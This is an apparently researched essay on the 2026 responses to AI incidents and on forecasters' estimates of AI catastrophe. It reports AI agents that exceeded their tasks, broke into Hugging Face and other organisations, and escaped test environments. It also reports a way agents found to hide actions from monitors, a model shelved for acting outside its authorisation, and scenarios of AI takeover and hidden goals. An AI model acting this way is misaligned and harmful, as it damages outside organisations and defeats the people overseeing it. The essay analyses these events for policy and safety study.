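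This is a second-hand report of an unnamed man's guess about politics. The guess is also convenient for him, since someone who believes that only a catastrophe can bring regulation has little reason to lobby for it now. The strongest version of his claim, that governments won't act before a disaster, is false, because the White House held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 without one. A weaker version, that governments won't pass binding laws until many people have died, is still open.

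### The break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

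Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said the agent had been running on OpenAI models. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and it later wrote that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks and entered other companies' systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

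Anthropic had this problem too. Its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

The July attack was close to ideal as a warning shot, because it was public, nobody seems to have been hurt, and the company responsible admitted it within days. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July.

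Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This is discouraging if we hope that small failures will teach developers to prevent a large one. OpenAI had many safety specialists, yet it stopped the work only after an attack on an outsider. But it had missed some of the signs, and people can't learn from a failure they haven't noticed. Better monitoring might have been enough to make the earlier signs useful.

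### The pauses

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job what could safely resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes these steps and a two-week pause in part of the company's training. The pause applied only to reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and only for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

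The company said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company said this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

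That could be a larger sacrifice than either of OpenAI's pauses, because it continues for as long as the monitoring does. If the monitored work used a fifth of the company's computing power, monitoring would take about 4% of the total, as much as Anthropic's estimated share for all its safety work. OpenAI didn't say in August how much of its work it monitors, so the real share could be much smaller or larger.

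Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, despite OpenAI's new safeguards, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It cut its training systems off from the internet, then had teams of its own agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October. Reuters reported the restart on 23 October, so some outsiders may have believed for three weeks that training was still on hold.

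In both pauses, OpenAI stopped the work it said it would stop and changed its systems before resuming, but it alone decided when the changes were good enough. METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

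The visit still gave outsiders unusually deep access to a developer's code, documents and staff. The resulting criticism was also more credible than it would have been coming from OpenAI. If evaluators gain the right to check a company's fixes and to say what it removed from their report, the arrangement could become a real constraint on the company.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or told users what it had done. This was the most visible commercial sacrifice of the autumn, because OpenAI gave up a finished product while its rivals were selling theirs. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

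Anthropic's six-week training delay was longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses. Amodei said it wasn't a response to any incident, although he was very likely thinking about the summer's events.

### Letters, accords and bills

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Employees of AI companies also called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

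People can become openly alarmed about AI without an agreed sign that AGI is near, which Yudkowsky's argument would not have led anyone to expect. When the heads of two rival companies said publicly that their industry should slow down, it became much harder to dismiss the same view as foolish when a senator or a junior engineer expressed it. But signing a letter or writing an essay still requires little of most people, though an employee who criticises her own industry takes some risk with her career.

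Governments responded mainly with voluntary arrangements. On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Reuters and Axios reported. Such a channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

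Four days later Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. According to AP, the accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external audits, but leaves room for regulation later. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. An auditor might find a danger that a company missed, but under a voluntary accord nobody can make the company act on it.

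The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, has more power. It can compel companies to produce documents and can take them to court for breaking existing law. On 30 September Reuters reported that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But existing law wasn't written to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the inquiry could lead only to smaller changes, such as better privacy notices.

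Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that there was no consensus in Congress and that the president remained opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

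The Democrats won both chambers in those elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Companies can decline the request, but from January the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

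The bills differ greatly in what they would require of developers. A Democratic rewrite of the Frontier Act would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that it would impose a pause on systems whose training used more than 10^25 calculations until a federal review process is running, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee in November.

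No party can pass such a law alone. The Democrats have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that would require the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review says Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license developers, make them liable for harm or charter them like banks.

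### What the response cost

A response matters more if it requires sacrifice, lasts, and doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people it restrains. By early December, no response on the list met all three conditions.

| Response | Cost to those who made or face it | Duration | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Delayed research | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | No |
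| OpenAI's wider monitoring | About 20% on top of the computing power it monitors | Continuing | No |
| Anthropic's August pause | Delayed tests and training | Several weeks | No |
| Amodei's essay and the employees' letter | Little money, some risk to careers | Not applicable | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | Delayed training of its most capable models | 11 days | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | About seven weeks, until its replacement | No |
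| US-China dialogue | Officials' time | Continuing | No |
| White House accord | Audits | Continuing | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Legal work, perhaps penalties | Continuing | Yes, under existing law |
| Anthropic's delay, disclosed in November | Later release of its next model | At least six weeks | No |
| Bills in Congress | Nothing until one passes | None yet | Yes, if one becomes law |

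OpenAI's two general pauses totaled 25 days, and each covered only part of its work. They were long enough to repair software but probably not to solve a hard research problem such as alignment. But the company also began to require stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. How much this slows OpenAI down will depend on how often it holds back a model that fails.

### Development continued

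OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. It had used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to build a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. If that result held in real use, the incident led directly to a safer product. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and within a month it had shelved Astra's successor over much the same fault. A score of 0% on one test is weak evidence about the next model, or even about the same model in a situation its developers didn't think of.

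Competition between developers didn't visibly ease. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both appeared between Astra's release in September and mid-November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Carbon 60 on a general index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with about 57 for September's Astra. The best models on sale in November were therefore clearly better than September's Astra, whatever the pauses delayed.

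The new models were also more dangerous by OpenAI's ratings. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests when it released the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. They may well, but OpenAI still released two versions of its flagship within eleven weeks.

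Trump had the authority to demand more but did not want to use it. AP reports that he resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. This is close to Bengio's fear that rivalry between countries would outweigh the risk of losing control.

### What else happened in 2026

The attack may not fully explain how developers and governments changed after July, because much else changed at the same time. OpenAI gave two reasons for its August measures: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest level in the company's risk policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The company has an interest in presenting its safeguards as foresight, but the second reason could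 have led to some of the same restrictions even if the models had never left their test.

The bills have mixed causes too. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill as saying that its main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. He had quit over fears that AI was getting out of control, so the summer's break-ins may have influenced the senators through him. If so, his resignation was one way the warning shot worked rather than a separate cause.

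The election would have taken place even without the AI incidents. It gave power to a party more willing to regulate, apparently helped by a backlash against data centres that had little to do with catastrophe. By December a spying scandal had added to the pressure. Lawmakers feared that Chinese intelligence had found a way to get powerful AI chips through Nvidia, the leading maker, and AP links the growing urgency in Congress that week to hearings on the affair.

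Some government actions began too early to be a response. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The White House intervened over GPT-5.6 in June.

Commercial motives are the hardest to separate from concern about safety. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both had reason to reassure investors and to avoid lawsuits from companies their models might break into. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product for a bank or a law firm, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

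The attack's influence is clearest where the response was immediate and addressed the same fault. OpenAI immediately stopped the kind of work that had led to the attack, and after a second escape it cut its training systems off from the internet. It's hard to think of another event that would have made it do either at that moment. The attack's influence is less clear in the longer August pause, which had a second cause, and even less clear in the bills, which had several.

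Five months is also a short time to judge legislators. The ozone treaty took 13 years, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states had passed their own laws. She may be right, but developers release new models every few months, and a law that takes years to pass would apply to systems far more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

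## Estimates of catastrophe that depend on the response

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to assume something about how hard people will try to prevent it. Surveys usually leave that assumption to the respondent. Two researchers who both answer 10% may therefore disagree deeply, because one thinks the danger is modest and the other thinks it is enormous but expects governments to deal with most of it. A few forecasters have stated their assumptions. Their figures are guesses, but readers can see how much difference each forecaster expects efforts at prevention to make.

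### Ord's allowance for effort

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10. By existential catastrophe he meant extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI accounted for more than half of his total risk of 1 in 6 from all causes.

When Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 10, he took into account the substantial efforts he expected people to make in response to the growing danger. If he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources unchanged, his estimates would have been "substantially higher". He compared humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and might have time to remove the other.

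Two bullets in six chambers give a 1 in 3 chance of death, so he seems to have expected effort to halve the total risk. He gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI. If effort also halved the risk from AI, that figure would be about 20%, but effort could easily reduce one danger more than another.

Campaigners who cite Ord's figure should therefore be careful about what they promise. The risk stays at 10% if people make the effort he expected, falls if they do more and rises if they do less. He didn't specify that effort, so nobody can check whether the pauses, accords and bills of 2026 exceed it.

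Ord had written that people would unite against a clear and present threat, but he noted in *The Precipice Revisited* that their unity during Covid-19 lasted only a few months before they divided along political and national lines. He was also disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for future pandemics. If the response to AI is equally weak, his estimate of 1 in 10 was too low.

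### Shah's figures for different amounts of effort

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a lower estimate in August 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that he saw roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists did nothing more to prevent it. Longtermists give priority to the long-term future, and many of them work on AI safety.

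Shah later gave rough figures for other amounts of effort. He put the risk at 1 in 20 with the work he expected from longtermists. If they did much more, it might be 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. If their work was very successful, he could imagine 1 in 1,000. He stressed that he had largely made these numbers up, and that the later ones were anchored on the original 1 in 10.

Shah's 1 in 1,000 estimate is the least useful of these because it assumes that prevention succeeds, not just that people work on it. Any forecaster can get a tiny risk by making that assumption. To use the estimate for planning, one would also need to know how likely a given amount of work is to succeed, and Shah didn't give that probability.

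Shah's other figures imply steeply diminishing returns. The expected effort removes five percentage points of risk, and a much larger effort removes only one or two more. His main reason was that other people would also act, rather than that extra research would be useless. He expected that before anyone made a decision as important as building very powerful AI, many people would raise most of the relevant concerns, and that society would be fairly cautious overall. More work by longtermists wouldn't bring a matching increase in everyone else's effort. So even in his scenario without further action by longtermists, plenty of people take the danger seriously.

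Shah then became more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI ability. He thought this might raise his estimate without longtermist action by about five points, to about 15%, and his overall estimate by about four, to about 9%. On these numbers, longtermist action removes half of the original risk but only a fifth of the added risk. He may have expected safety work to help so little with sudden jumps because they would leave people less time to notice and correct a fault.

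He was optimistic in 2019 mostly because he expected AI to progress gradually. He thought AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in a way that killed everyone, and that developers would fix the causes. The incidents of 2026 only partly support this view. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards after the July attack, but it had missed or failed to act on earlier signs.

Shah led the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He said developers were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, so models would more naturally learn to seek quick rewards than to pursue ambitious long-term goals.

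Shah did not expect every part of the response to keep up. He expected AI that speeds up research on making models more capable to also speed up research on making them safe, provided that companies spend the computing power. Laws and institutions require different skills, and he doubted that the people who work on them would want to use AI to go faster. In 2019 he had reasoned that the companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, but he now advised outsiders to treat them as apathetic. He said they do care but can make only a few safety changes at a time, because any change to a model may upset many other things it has to do well. Shah works for one of these companies, so he has both inside knowledge and a reason to be charitable.

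### Kokotajlo's slowdown

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used for her model's 75% risk. In July 2026, the group published *AI 2040*, which introduces Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal meant to work even if both governments try to cheat, since neither trusts the other. The governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for huge data centres, and move them to sites that the other country can inspect. The group thinks this would account for 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than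 a decade to become dangerous. The two countries raise the permitted level of AI ability together and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts. They then put vast numbers of these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

Even then, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026. He thinks the most likely cause is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years, when they know least. The deal could also collapse, for instance because of a war over Taiwan, and both countries might then race again with far more chips than before. Plan A would have them destroy the new chips if the deal collapsed, but Tom Davidson, who has criticised the plan, fears that they might not. He would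 prefer to limit new chips and let software improve, which Kokotajlo called a reasonable alternative.

He said that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. Like other pessimists, he fears that a clever system with the wrong goals would hide them until nobody could stop it. He is sure that a few months of delay would not be enough to solve this problem, and he isn't certain that even a decade would be unless trustworthy AI systems do much of the research.

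Shah and Kokotajlo disagree less about today's models than the gap between their estimates suggests. Kokotajlo thought the models that attacked Hugging Face were probably just pursuing a high score on a test, the kind of short-term goal Shah would expect. But he expects more ambitious failures once developers train AI to run companies or fight wars over months or years. Researchers can check part of this by watching whether models trained on longer tasks begin to pursue longer-term goals. Shah should raise his estimate if they do, and Kokotajlo should lower his if they don't.

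Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that it assumes political leaders will connect AI with the US rivalry with China, when most politicians see these as separate subjects. The dialogue on AI that the US and China announced in September slightly weakens this objection.

### Greenblatt's five levels

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, covered a wider range of responses. Ryan Greenblatt studies how to control untrustworthy AI at Redwood Research. He described five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before:

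- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation buys ten years for safety work.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He put it at about 45% under Plan D, which he considered close to the present situation and which might mean ten people in each company.

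If those numbers are right, going from almost no effort to a team of ten people at each company removes 30 points of risk, and going from there to a ten-year international agreement removes another 38. A few committed employees are also far easier to obtain than a treaty, which helps to explain why Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D even though Plan A is much safer. But a company that has such a team probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't. Its managers may be more careful in general, and that may account for some of the 30 points.

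### Whether present conduct rules out a low estimate

A 2026 forum post argues that, given the present level of effort, a risk of extinction below 25% is implausible. Its author contrasts AI development with the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked out minute details and planned for remote possibilities. By the author's count, AI developers spend over 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. They also abandon promises that become inconvenient, and plan to have AI solve the alignment problem that they can't solve themselves. Cryptographers may spend two to five years trying to break a new cipher before anyone relies on it, but AI developers have no comparable practice. The author also thinks that pessimists rarely reach powerful positions in AI companies, which leaves the decisions to optimists.

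Much of this description is fair, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a good example. The 100 to 1 ratio looks too high for Anthropic, though, since 6% of its research computing went to safety in the week it measured, a ratio of about 16 to 1. More importantly, a list of failings describes how hard people are trying, but the risk also depends on how hard the problem is. Some countries did little about the year 2000 problem and still had few failures. Someone who agrees with Shah that AI probably won't develop catastrophic goals by default can accept every item on the list and still put the risk at 10%.

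The argument is more persuasive to people who already think alignment is very hard. Its author gave an 80% chance of human extinction in the ten years after someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, but accepted that the overall risk might be below 25% if superintelligence were 30 years away, or if companies took the problem seriously and invested accordingly. So the 25% is conditional too, and someone who expects companies to behave much better needn't accept it.

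### Different efforts, different outcomes

These figures depend on the efforts of different groups, so they don't fit on a single scale from little effort to a great deal. Shah's condition concerned longtermists, a small group, while Ord was thinking of humanity as a whole and Kokotajlo's condition concerned two governments. Congress and the Chinese government could do a lot even if longtermists did nothing.

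| Forecaster | Whose effort | Effort assumed | Outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Humanity | The substantial response he expected | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Ord | Humanity | Business as usual | The same | "Substantially higher" |
| Shah | Longtermists | No further action | Extinction caused by misaligned AI | 10%, later about 15% |
| Shah | Longtermists | What he expected | The same | 5%, later about 9% |
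| Shah | Longtermists | Much more | The same | 3–4%, before his later increase |
| Kokotajlo | The US and China | Plan A | Total catastrophe | About 15% |
| Kokotajlo | Everyone | Current conditions | AI turns on people | More than 50% |
| Greenblatt | Governments and companies | Ten-year international agreement | AI takeover | 7% |
| Greenblatt | Governments and companies | Almost none | AI takeover | 75% |

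The estimates also cover different outcomes. An AI could take control and leave most people alive. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die from one at 11%. Shah's figures also exclude catastrophes in which people misuse AI, while Ord's wider definition could include them if the misuse did permanent harm. The difference between Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% therefore doesn't show that one of them thinks slowdowns work twice as well as the other does.

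It is safer to compare figures from the same forecaster, because the definitions usually stay the same. Shah expected longtermists to roughly halve a fairly small risk. Greenblatt thought the strongest response would cut the risk by nine-tenths compared with almost no response. Both could be right, because Shah's estimate concerns the work of one group and Greenblatt's concerns the work of whole governments.

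### Adding up the responses

Forecasters can combine conditional estimates into an overall one. They multiply the probability of each response by the risk under that response, and add up the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(response 1) × risk under response 1 + P(response 2) × risk under response 2 + …

Suppose that only two things can happen, and that Plan A has a 10% chance, which is within the range that Kokotajlo's team gives. The risk under it is 15%. Kokotajlo said only that AI turning on people was more likely than not under current conditions, so 55% without the deal is an assumption. The total is then

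0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 55% = 51%

If campaigners and diplomats could double the chance of a deal to 20%, the total would be

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 55% = 47%

Doubling the chance of the most ambitious agreement anyone has proposed lowers the total by only four points, because the deal would still have only a 20% chance of happening. To bring the total down to 25%, that chance would have to rise to 75%. But at Jones's figure of $10 million a life, four points are worth about $400,000 per American, far more than any campaign or negotiation would cost. Nobody knows how much money or effort it would take to raise the chance of a deal by ten points.

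The gain from effort depends on the gap between the two risks, which is 40 points here. If the risk were 5% with a strong response and 10% without, making that response ten points more likely would lower the total by only half a point. For someone who puts the risk at 95% with the deal and 99% without it, making the deal ten points more likely would lower the total by even less, 0.4 points. So the people with the most reason to act are those who think the right response would make a large difference, not necessarily those who think the situation is desperate.

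Using only two possibilities is also too simple. A future without Plan A might include a complete shutdown of AI development, which Kokotajlo's group considered, or one of Greenblatt's weaker plans. A proper calculation would have a separate term for each, and those terms could lower the 55%.

### Responding because the danger is greater

Futures with a deal probably differ in other ways from futures without one, so the gap between 15% and 55% is probably not the amount of risk that a deal would remove.

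Governments are more likely to sign a drastic agreement if something has frightened them. If the United States and China halted all large training runs after a secret briefing, the halt might make everyone safer. But someone who heard about it might sensibly become more worried, because it would suggest that both governments had seen something terrible.

Ord used climate change to distinguish between reducing a risk and learning that it was smaller than previously thought. The worst projections of warming now look less likely partly because people have lowered the risk by cutting greenhouse gas emissions below what they would have been under business as usual. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely than they had believed.

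Forecasts about AI can also change either because people are reducing the risk or because forecasters learn more about how dangerous AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the three worried participants who lowered their estimates because of growing attention to AI risk thought that people were reducing it. A researcher who lowers her estimate because new models turn out to be easy to align has learned something about the danger, even if nobody has tried harder to reduce it. A strong response can involve both at once, and they can move an estimate in opposite directions.

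A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Take 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them AI is very dangerous, and without a deal 80% of those end in catastrophe. In the other 50 it is less dangerous, and 20% do. A deal halves the risk wherever governments sign one. Here is what a perfectly informed forecaster would report, depending on where they sign:

| Where governments sign | Risk given a deal | Risk given no deal | Catastrophes in 100 futures |
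|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 50% | 50 |
| In 25 of the dangerous futures | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| In all 50 dangerous futures | 40% | 20% | 30 |
| In 25 of the less dangerous futures | 10% | 60% | 47.5 |

When governments sign in half of the dangerous futures, the risk is 40% both with and without a deal, so the deal looks useless, although it prevents ten catastrophes. When they sign in all of the dangerous futures, the deal seems to double the risk, although it prevents 20. In the last row, the deal appears to cut the risk from 60% to 10%, but it averts just two or three catastrophes because governments sign only where there was less to prevent. Statisticians distinguish the risk in futures where a deal happens, written P(catastrophe | deal), from the risk if someone brought a deal about regardless of the circumstances, written P(catastrophe | do(deal)).

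There are reasons to expect errors in both directions for AI. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that in three or four of them, countries agreed to shut down most data centres and start again slowly, because an AI had escaped and was hiding on the internet. As in the middle rows of the table, the strongest response came where things had already gone badly wrong.

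Plan A resembles the last row more closely. Astral Codex Ten says that the scenario makes the American government wise and farsighted by "narrative fiat", while other countries behave realistically. A government that wise would probably reduce the risk in many other ways, such as hiring capable regulators and refusing to put untested AI in charge of weapons. The 15% may therefore be low partly because of the government and not the deal. If an ordinary government signed the same text under pressure from voters, the risk could easily be higher than 15%. So the worked example probably overstates what a more likely deal would achieve, though nobody can say by how much.

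The tabletop exercises avoid part of the problem. In about ten of them, the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to attempt something like Plan A, so the agreement couldn't be a reaction to an earlier disaster in the game. These games went much better on average than the others, but some still ended badly. In roughly two, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent, so they learned little about alignment. After a few years a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

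Imposing the deal makes this a fairer comparison, but ten games is a small sample, and the result depends on what the players believe. The person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned, which is what forecasters disagree about. The games can reveal ways an agreement might fail that its designers hadn't considered, but not how likely it is to fail.

Surveys could get more useful answers from forecasters by asking them to imagine that a coin toss decides whether governments sign a deal next year, instead of asking for the risk in futures where a deal happens. They could also ask separately about cases where alignment proves easy and cases where it proves hard, and how likely a strong response would be in each. Readers could then see whether a respondent expects governments to act only in the hard cases, and work out how much of the danger she expects the response itself to remove.

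## Models of how concern lowers or raises the risk

Forecasters estimate how much a stronger response would help, but their figures don't show how it would help. Models set out the steps between concern and outcome. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the models are better for showing which assumptions make concern lower or raise the risk than for estimating the risk itself.

### Four ways to survive

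The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years. By their definition, humanity fails to survive if it dies out, if its population collapses for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four main ways to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
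- **Cultural plateau:** people ban research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

One success is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier defences have already failed:

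P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Someone who gives each defence a 50% chance of working gets a P(doom) of 6.25%. Chances of 10% each give 65.6%, and chances of 90% each give 0.01%. The three philosophers think 90% for each defence is unreasonably confident. Even someone who is 80% sure that a barrier or a ban will stop powerful AI must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total under 5%.

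More resolve would help some of the four more than others. It can't create a scientific barrier, and it helps alignment only if researchers can solve the problem. A ban depends almost entirely on resolve. Oversight also depends on it heavily, because companies must pay for monitoring and then act on what they find. The table uses four sets of chances from the paper and adds 20 percentage points, first to the ban alone and then to both the ban and oversight.

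| View | Barrier, ban, alignment, oversight | P(doom) | Ban +20 points | Ban and oversight +20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Hopes mostly for alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Hopes mostly for a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 34.2% | 26.6% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 51.0% | 39.7% |

The same increase in resolve lowers the pessimist's estimate of the risk by 26 percentage points and the moderate optimist's by only four. But the pessimist may doubt that any campaign could add 20 points to either defence's chance of success, and that doubt may be why he assigns such low chances.

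Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the defences depend on one another, provided that each probability assumes the earlier defences failed. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a ban and oversight each have an 80% chance of success in a careful world and a 20% chance in a careless one. Each succeeds 50% of the time on average, so the moderate optimist might still report a total of 6.25%. If the other two defences stay at 50%, the correct total is 8.5%, because a world that failed to ban dangerous AI is probably careless, and oversight will probably fail there too.

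When both defences depend on how careful people are, the overall risk is higher, but concern also reduces it more. In the example, the risk is 16% in the careless world and 1% in the careful one, because careful people strengthen both defences at once.

### A race between developers

A ban is hard to achieve partly because each developer would keep the rewards of building powerful AI, while everyone would share the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI.

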